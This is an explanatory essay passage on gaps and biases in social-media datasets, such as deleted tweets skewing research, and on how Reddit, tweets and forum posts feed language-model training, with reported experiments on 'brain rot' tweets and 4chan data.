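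*Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?* (2026) compares how people on Bluesky reposted in four 90-day periods. It excludes five days when data collection was interrupted or incomplete. All five were Saturdays, and four fell in the same period, which therefore lacks about a third of its Saturdays. If people repost differently at weekends, that period isn't quite comparable with the others. The effect is probably small, and readers can check for it only because the researchers published the dates.

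The dates on Bluesky posts can also be wrong. *A Blue Start* warns that people who write directly to the network, rather than through Bluesky's app, can give a post any date. A study of who used a phrase first should rely on when each post arrived in the firehose.

Nobody seems to have tested Bluesky data as thoroughly as Morstatter and colleagues tested Twitter data, although it would be easier. Researchers could compare what they recorded from the firehose with the public records of a random set of accounts, which hold everything those users haven't deleted.

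The research tools that platforms run themselves are harder to check. In Bekavac and Mayer's test, the official tools left out many posts and up to 83% of the information attached to posts. Some limited researchers to about 1,000 requests a week. Until September 2024, TikTok's tool returned inaccurate figures and omitted data on some videos that anyone could still watch, according to *TikTok's Research API* (2025). The errors probably affected studies of the June 2024 European elections, and researchers who relied only on the tool had no easy way to detect them.

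### Posts that have disappeared

ID-only datasets shrink as posts disappear, and *This Sample seems to be good enough!* measures how fast this happened on Twitter. Within 24 hours 6.1% of tweets had gone, and within ten days 10.8%. After a month 84.4% were left. For tweets at least a month old, the researchers fitted a curve to the share still available after *x* days:

share left = 0.46 + 0.40 × e^(−0.0017*x*)

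The share of tweets that can still be retrieved falls quickly at first, then levels off at about 46%. By this formula, about half of the complete day of tweets from 2022 would still be retrievable now. This is a rough guess, because the formula can't account for people who left Twitter after Elon Musk bought it.

Researchers have also refetched particular collections and counted the posts that were still available. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* covers 147 million tweets about 30 events, including the Super Bowl and the Ebola outbreak. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) uses the Internet Archive's live recordings of Twitter to see which tweets later disappeared.

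| Tweets about | Posted | Refetched | Still available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 news and sports events | 2012–2016 | May 2016 | 81.4% | *A Longitudinal Assessment* |
| 20 online outrages | 2011–2014 | March 2022 | 45% | *This Sample seems to be good enough!* |
| Anything (random) | 2020 | October 2021 | 61% | Elmas |
| The iPhone | 2020 | October 2021 | 70% | Elmas |
| QAnon | 2020 | October 2021 | 15% | Elmas |

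The formula predicts that about 64% of the random tweets from 2020 would still be available, close to the 61% that Elmas found, so the general rate of loss seems well established. The 15% for tweets about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about American politics, is far below the curve because Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts that promoted it.

The two studies disagree about whether the remaining tweets still represent the whole. *A Longitudinal Assessment* concludes that their text largely does, although follower counts and other details don't. Its main test is weak evidence for this because it compares how often words occur on average and ignores which words they are. A second test compares the two versions word by word and finds them almost identical, but very common words dominate that result.

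Elmas examined which users and tweets had disappeared. In the QAnon set, supporters' slogans were mostly gone, and the remaining tweets were more likely to contain the phrase "conspiracy theory". Anyone who refetched the set would conclude that people on Twitter had mostly attacked QAnon. Even in the random set, the average author leaned slightly Republican before the losses and slightly Democratic after them, though Elmas could estimate the author's politics for only 15% of those tweets.

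The bias was milder in a set of tweets about immigration. Of the tweets that presented immigrants as a threat, 45.6% survived, compared with 65.5% of those that presented them as victims. Threats were still the most common theme among the surviving tweets, but a researcher using them would have misjudged the size of its lead.

### How deletion hides abuse

*This Sample seems to be good enough!* warns that people who study abuse with refetched tweets may end up measuring how well Twitter removes it. Suppose, as an invented example, that people write 10,000 posts, of which 8% are abusive. If moderators and authors later remove 40% of the abusive posts and 10% of the others, researchers who refetch the posts will find that about 5.5% are abusive.

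| | Written | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 800 | 320 | 480 |
| Other | 9,200 | 920 | 8,280 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,240 | 8,760 |

A researcher who fetches the posts afterwards finds 480 abusive posts among 8,760, or 5.5%. This estimate is almost a third too low, even though nearly 88% of the posts are still available.

The mistake gets worse if the researcher compares years. Say that people write just as much abuse the next year, but the platform gets better at finding it and 70% of abusive posts disappear. Only 240 of the 8,520 remaining posts, or 2.8%, are abusive. The researcher would report that abuse had halved. Victims may well have seen less of it, but people wrote as much as before.

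*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* and *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* deliberately exclude posts that users or moderators had removed. This respects people who changed their minds, and the resulting bias matters little for a study of how people use ChatGPT. In a study of harassment, the same exclusion would remove much of the evidence.

### Researchers study the platforms they can reach

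For years, social-media research relied heavily on Twitter. In 2013, a speaker opened ICWSM, a leading social-media conference, by jokingly welcoming people to the "International Conference on Twitter Analysis". According to *Measuring Online Behavior Change with Observational Studies* (2023), Twitter supplied data for 87% of the social-media studies in its field.

Saha and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)*, searched the titles and abstracts of 2,139 contributions to the same conference for platform names. Twitter appeared in 45.7% of those from 2012 to 2016 and 24.8% of those from 2022 to 2026. Reddit's share rose from 1.2% to 15.4%. In 2026, Reddit appeared in about 30 papers, Twitter or X in 29 and Bluesky in three. These figures are only a rough measure of which platforms researchers study, because an abstract can name a platform without the paper using its data.

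Part of the change comes from platforms closing access to posts. For *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (2026), researchers tried four ways of getting posts from X, and all failed. Reddit's public data was still available without an account, so they ended up studying how graduate students on Reddit use AI. They also thought Reddit suited the subject, because people there can admit to difficulties under a pseudonym. But they couldn't check whether students on X said anything different.

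Researchers have a decent reason to keep using familiar platforms. After more than a decade of tests, they know a good deal about how Twitter and Reddit data mislead, and a study can allow for a flaw that someone has measured. Nobody has comparable measurements for most private groups and smaller platforms. A careful study of Reddit can therefore be trusted as a study of Reddit, but its findings may not hold for people who never post there.

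### What researchers can correct

If a researcher knows what share of each kind of post has survived, arithmetic can undo the bias. In the example with 10,000 posts, 60% of the abusive posts and 90% of the others were left. Dividing the 480 remaining abusive posts by 0.6 gives 800, and dividing the 8,280 others by 0.9 gives 9,200, so abusive posts made up 8% of the original total. Finding the survival rates is harder because it requires a sample that someone recorded live. Elmas recommends comparing refetched tweets with such a sample.

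Counts are also easier to correct than networks. *Variation across Scales* (2020) finds that, for counts per person or hashtag, Twitter withheld tweets from its free stream at a roughly uniform rate. Twitter also reported how many it had withheld, so a researcher who received half of the tweets could double the counts and be about right. But the missing tweets distorted the paths by which tweets spread from person to person.

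Careful sampling also helps. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* sampled at most 100 posts and 100 comments from each community each month, so that the largest communities wouldn't dominate the sample. The researchers left out very short posts, found that this affected their results for posts but not for comments, and adjusted for it.

Weighting can't make up for a group of posts that has disappeared completely. Elmas, for example, found American trending topics from 2020 with no tweets left. Weighting also can't represent people who never joined the platform or never donated their posts to a collection such as the Community Archive.

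Elmas's other recommendation is to share full text instead of identifiers. That would protect findings, but it would also keep posts available after people had deleted them. The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because suspended accounts explain 54% of the missing tweets in the sets that Elmas could check, and deletions only 34%. A release could keep the text of suspended accounts' tweets and drop the ones that users had deleted, which would recover about half of what was lost without overriding anyone's decision to delete. Twitter's developer agreement didn't allow this, because it required researchers to delete stored tweets once they were gone from the platform, whatever the reason.

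## What language models learn from social-media posts

The gaps in collections of posts that distort research also affect developers who train models on them, but a gap matters to developers only if it makes the model worse. Much of the argument over permission depends on how much worse a model would be without posts. If the difference is small, developers could ask authors first and lose little when people refuse, but if it is large, refusals would make models substantially worse and authors have something valuable to withhold.

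### How posts get into a model

Developers sometimes include posts directly in the training text. The best-documented examples are the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first of these models, lists 80 billion tokens of Reddit text, 2,180 billion from web pages and 342 billion of code.

Developers can also use posts to choose which other pages a model trains on. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI kept only web pages linked in a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, a score based on other users' votes, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). The resulting collection, WebText, had about 8 million documents, which *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022) traces to 45 million links. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes the karma rule as a rough test of a page's quality. Votes from a few friends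 could be enough to pass it.

Those votes also affected GPT-3. OpenAI trained a classifier on WebText, Wikipedia and books and used it to filter Common Crawl, so Reddit users' preferences helped select pages that nobody had linked to on Reddit.

The Allen Institute trained a filter to score web pages for quality when it prepared data for the models in *Olmo 3* (2025). The filter's examples of good text included chatbot conversations and ELI5, a set of answers from Reddit forums such as "Explain Like I'm Five". *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) shows that ELI5 also records how many upvotes each answer received. The institute then sorted web pages by topic and score, discarded low-scoring ones and repeated some of the best up to seven times. Someone who refuses to let developers train on her posts may not have thought about this use, in which her answers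 help train a filter that selects other people's pages for the language model.

Developers can also rewrite posts. *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (2019) turned 3.7 billion Reddit comments into training examples for dialogue systems, treating each comment as a reply and the comments above it as the conversation so far. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute had a commercial model, GPT-4o mini, turn posts and comments from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. The questions keep the facts people explained to each other but lose most of their wording.

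### What the open corpora contain

Olmo 3's main training mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic documents and 7% from code. Reddit appears as a separate source only in the next stage, a shorter run on 100 billion tokens that the developers chose to improve particular skills. The rewritten Reddit questions make up 5.9 billion of those, or about 0.1% of all tokens in the two stages.

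But training data that leaves out Reddit as a source still contains posts, because web pages include them. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, labelled 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text by format. Comment sections made up 8.3% and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. The comment category includes general discussion forums, because the labelling model couldn't reliably distinguish them from comment sections. It also includes comments under news articles, so the share from social platforms must be smaller. If Olmo 3's web pages had the same mix, they would contain about 400 billion tokens of comments and forum discussion, five times the Reddit text in the first OLMo. The real figure could be quite different, since the institute cleaned and filtered its pages in its own way.

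The Italian forum collection is much more concentrated, with about 15% of its text coming from a technology forum, hwupgrade, and about 9% from politics. Rinaldi and colleagues counted nearly 30 billion words, or about 82 billion tokens, as much as the first OLMo took from Reddit. The researchers expect the messages to help models hold conversations, solve practical problems and recognise insults, but they didn't train a model to test this. They warn that the messages also contain errors, hoaxes and abuse, which could make them worse training text.

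Outsiders can't make a similar inventory for Meta or xAI. Both companies train on posts from their own platforms, so they evidently think the posts are worth using, but that doesn't show how much the posts improve a model.

### Training on the posts that people liked most

The most discussed experiment on posts is by Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. "Brain rot" is a popular term for what too much trivial online content supposedly does to people. From a million public tweets, they built two sets of 1.22 million tokens each. One held tweets of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The other held tweets of more than 100 tokens with none.

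They took four open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and trained each one further on the tweets. They then trained each model on 5,000 examples of following instructions, so that it would still answer questions properly. The table shows the largest effect, which was on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The table's third column comes from a check in which the extra training used ordinary, cleaned web pages.

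| Test | Before | After web pages | After long, ignored tweets | After short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 66.6 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 75.2 | 68.0 | 88.8 |

Training on popular tweets lowered scores the most, but any extra training lowered them, and on the science questions ordinary web pages lowered them more than long tweets did. About half of the 20-point drop after training on popular tweets also appeared after training on web pages, so social media doesn't explain the whole drop.

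The science score fell as the share of popular tweets rose. It was 72.1 when all the tokens came from long, ignored tweets, 71.2 when a fifth came from popular ones, 69.3 when half did, and 64.1 when four-fifths did.

Popularity mattered separately from length. When Xing and colleagues selected tweets only by popularity, the gap on the science questions was 16.6 points, compared with 10 when they selected only by length. Length mattered more for finding information in long texts. The popular tweets were angrier and more negative on average, which might be part of the reason, though the experiment can't show that. OpenAI's karma rule treated votes as a sign of quality, and this result suggests that they can be a bad sign when developers train on the posts themselves. (OpenAI was using votes to choose linked pages, so the result doesn't show that its rule was a mistake.)

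The researchers also defined junk by content. A language model labelled tweets as junk if they contained material such as clickbait, conspiracy theories or boasting, and its labels matched human judgement 76% of the time. Training on junk alone lowered the science score from 76.6 to 67.7. When better tweets made up a fifth of the training tokens, the score was 77.6.

After training on popular tweets, the model got most of its wrong answers by skipping the reasoning, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers included no reasoning at all. This is a fairly natural result of training only on very short texts, although short tweets chosen without regard to popularity led to the same failure in only 30% of wrong answers. Using ten times as many instruction examples partly restored performance, but the science score remained about 17 points below the original.

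The study's claims about personality are much weaker. On a multiple-choice test, the Llama model's score for psychopathy rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on the popular tweets, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the long, ignored ones. Another model, Qwen2.5 7B, stayed near 1 whichever tweets it was trained on. The score is poor evidence of what the tweets taught, because it rose so much even after harmless training, and in one model but not another.

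The other three models lost between 4 and 7 points on the science questions, compared with 15 for Llama. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama lost 5 points on the harder science questions, this time without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers reported only a comparison with the untouched model, so some of that loss could come from continued training in general.

This experiment differs greatly from an ordinary training run. Olmo 3's main mix is nearly five million times as large as either set of tweets, and its posts are surrounded by other text. In the experiment, the models trained on tweets alone, going through them three times after their main training had finished. When the researchers made each training step ten times smaller, the gap on long texts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. They also left out more than 95% of the tweets they started with, which were too long, too short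 or too unpopular for either set. The nurse's complaint would have been left out too, since it is short and presumably got only a few likes.

The study is a good reason not to update a finished model with a stream of viral posts. It doesn't show that mixing ordinary posts into trillions of other tokens makes a model worse, and it doesn't compare a model trained with posts from the start to one trained without them.

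### Adding 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Olmo models, each with about a billion parameters, from scratch on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models at each level to reduce the effect of chance.

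Models trained on more 4chan text generally wrote more toxic text before any treatment, but their toxicity was also easier to reduce. The researchers tried several treatments, including a polite instruction in the prompt, further training on examples of preferred answers, and steering, which shifts some of the model's internal activity away from toxic text while it writes. The table gives an automated scorer's toxicity ratings, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts, many of them hostile to minorities.

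| Treatment | Clean text only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Their explanation is that a model with few examples of abuse represents it internally in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing the abuse also damages those ideas. With more examples, the model separates abuse more cleanly, and it can be suppressed more precisely. In support, they found that simple classifiers recognised abuse slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on 25% 4chan text than from that of the clean model.

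Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and the decline was larger than the clean model's. Weak steering had almost no effect on the 4chan model's predictions and still left it less toxic than the clean model under medium steering. The benefit was largest when 4chan data made up 10% of the training data and shrank above that.

Li and colleagues studied one small model and one forum, which is too little evidence for their claim to have settled whether developers should filter toxic text out of training data. A company that serves its model over the internet can apply the steering itself, but people who download an open model can switch the steering off, leaving them with the more toxic version. The result agrees with earlier work. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce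 it and also worse at recognising it, which matters to anyone building a moderation tool.

### What posts do for exam scores

The Allen Institute tested its rewritten Reddit questions before using them. It continued training one model on 10 billion tokens, half from the Reddit questions and half from web pages, and compared that model with one trained on 10 billion tokens from web pages alone.

| Test | Web pages only | Half Reddit questions |
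|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| ARC, school science questions | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| Questions that need a written answer | 53.4 | 52.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| Minerva, harder mathematics | 6.1 | 4.5 |

The Olmo work's closest measure of what posts add to a model's ability is a gain of about three points on multiple-choice exams, which came with small losses elsewhere. The gain may owe as much to the format as to Reddit, because the developers turned the posts into multiple-choice questions and then tested the model on multiple-choice questions. Questions that other developers generated from ordinary web pages raised scores on the non-science exams by 1.9 points, compared with a little over two for the Reddit questions. The two tests used slightly different comparisons, but the web-page questions would apparently have been a decent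 substitute for a developer who couldn't use Reddit.

Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of web text and calculated which mixture would do best. For MMLU, the best mixture tripled the share of question-and-answer forums, to 2.4%, and kept the share of comment sections about the same. For a test of everyday common sense, the best mixture cut both shares by about 40%. For the two tests together, it raised question-and-answer forums to 2.8%, cut comment sections to 6.2%, and removed adverts and customer reviews almost entirely.

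Comments and forum discussions seem worth including in the training mix, though not as a large share. The researchers warn that such predictions are sensitive to noise and may not hold for larger models. They also changed all the formats at once, so the improvement from the new mixture can't be credited to comments.

Quality filters also differ in how they treat comments. A filter whose examples of good text included ELI5 kept 1.5 times the usual share of comment sections and 3.2 times the share of question-and-answer forums. A filter that rated pages for educational value halved the comment sections. If a developer uses the ELI5 filter and then finds that forum text is high in quality, that finding partly reflects the examples used to build the filter.

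### What posts teach that other text doesn't

All of these tests cover school knowledge, reasoning, computer code or safety. None measures whether a model understands slang, sarcasm or badly typed questions, where posts ought to help most. Researchers have trained models specifically on tweets because ordinary models handle short, messy text poorly, and posts probably help with this at least a little. But sellers of data usually claim broader benefits than a better understanding of posts.

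Social-media posts may also help models learn about recent events, since people discuss an earthquake on X long before anyone writes an encyclopedia article about it. However, a chatbot can look up new posts without being trained on them, and this may work better for news because training data doesn't cover events after it was collected. Some archives are already old. In the Italian collection, Usenet messages peak in 2003 and forum messages in 2008, so a model that relied on it heavily would learn a lot about how Italians wrote before most of them had smartphones.

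The case for training on posts is strongest in languages with less text online. Rinaldi and colleagues report that Italian makes up about 2% of Common Crawl and English 44%. Olmo 3's developers started with 8.1 trillion tokens of cleaned English web pages. If Italian pages survived cleaning at the same rate, they would contain about 370 billion tokens, and the forum collection would add more than a fifth to that. The Reddit text in the first OLMo would add only 1% to the English pages. This is a rough estimate, and some of the forum messages may already be in Common Crawl, but the difference is large enough that a rule that wouldn't hurt an English model could matter a great deal for a smaller language. Icelandic and Welsh would presumably be worse off than Italian.

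Language filtering can undo this advantage. Olmo 3's developers kept only pages that a classifier identified as English, so they would have discarded a Welsh post before assessing its value.

### Whose words the model gets

A model trained on social-media posts gets the most text from the accounts that post the most, and some of those are automated. Pfeffer and colleagues ran a bot detector over the 40 million accounts that tweeted on the day they studied in September 2022. Nearly 20% looked more like bots than not, and the proportion was higher among accounts that posted over a thousand times. Bot detectors make many mistakes, so the exact figure is doubtful. The first minute of each hour also had 15.5% more tweets than the minute before, which is hard to explain without automated posting.

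Removing duplicates helps with some of this. Half of that day's tweets were retweets, and deleting exact copies, as Olmo 3's developers did with web pages, would stop a viral tweet from counting thousands of times. It wouldn't reduce the influence of a prolific author who writes something slightly different each time.

The imbalance is probably more important when posts serve as a filter. Reddit's users aren't representative of the public, and their votes decided which pages went into WebText. A page about cars or programming was more likely to get the 3 karma it needed than an equally good page about something Reddit users don't care about. Because OpenAI then used WebText to help filter the data for GPT-3, these preferences could also affect the selection of text by people who had never used Reddit. How far this changed the models' opinions is unknown. The experiments described here measured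 toxicity and a kind of personality, but not political or moral views.

### How much worse would a model be without posts?

One author's posts almost certainly have no effect on what a language model learns. A thousand posts of 30 tokens each would make up about five billionths of Olmo 3's main training mix.

The evidence suggests that leaving out Reddit makes models slightly worse in English. Olmo 3 did not use Reddit as a separate source in its main training, and an alternative to the rewritten questions worked nearly as well. Comparing the scores of Olmo 3 and the first OLMo wouldn't settle the matter, because the developers changed nearly everything else between them. The fees that Google and OpenAI pay Reddit don't settle it either, because they cover more than training text.

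Nobody in this literature has trained the same model twice, once with all posts and forums and once without any, and tested it on conversation and slang as well as exams. A university group could do this at a small scale. Wettig and colleagues have published their labelled web pages, so the group could replace the comment sections and forums with other text and train a billion-parameter model on the result. It would be harder to predict whether the finding holds for a model a thousand times larger.

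Companies that sell or train on posts are best placed to test what posts contribute to large models. Reddit's customers could compare models trained with and without its text, and Meta could do the same with Europeans' posts. They may well have done so privately. Until one of them publishes the results, their claims that posts are essential deserve about as much trust as any other seller's or buyer's justification for a deal.
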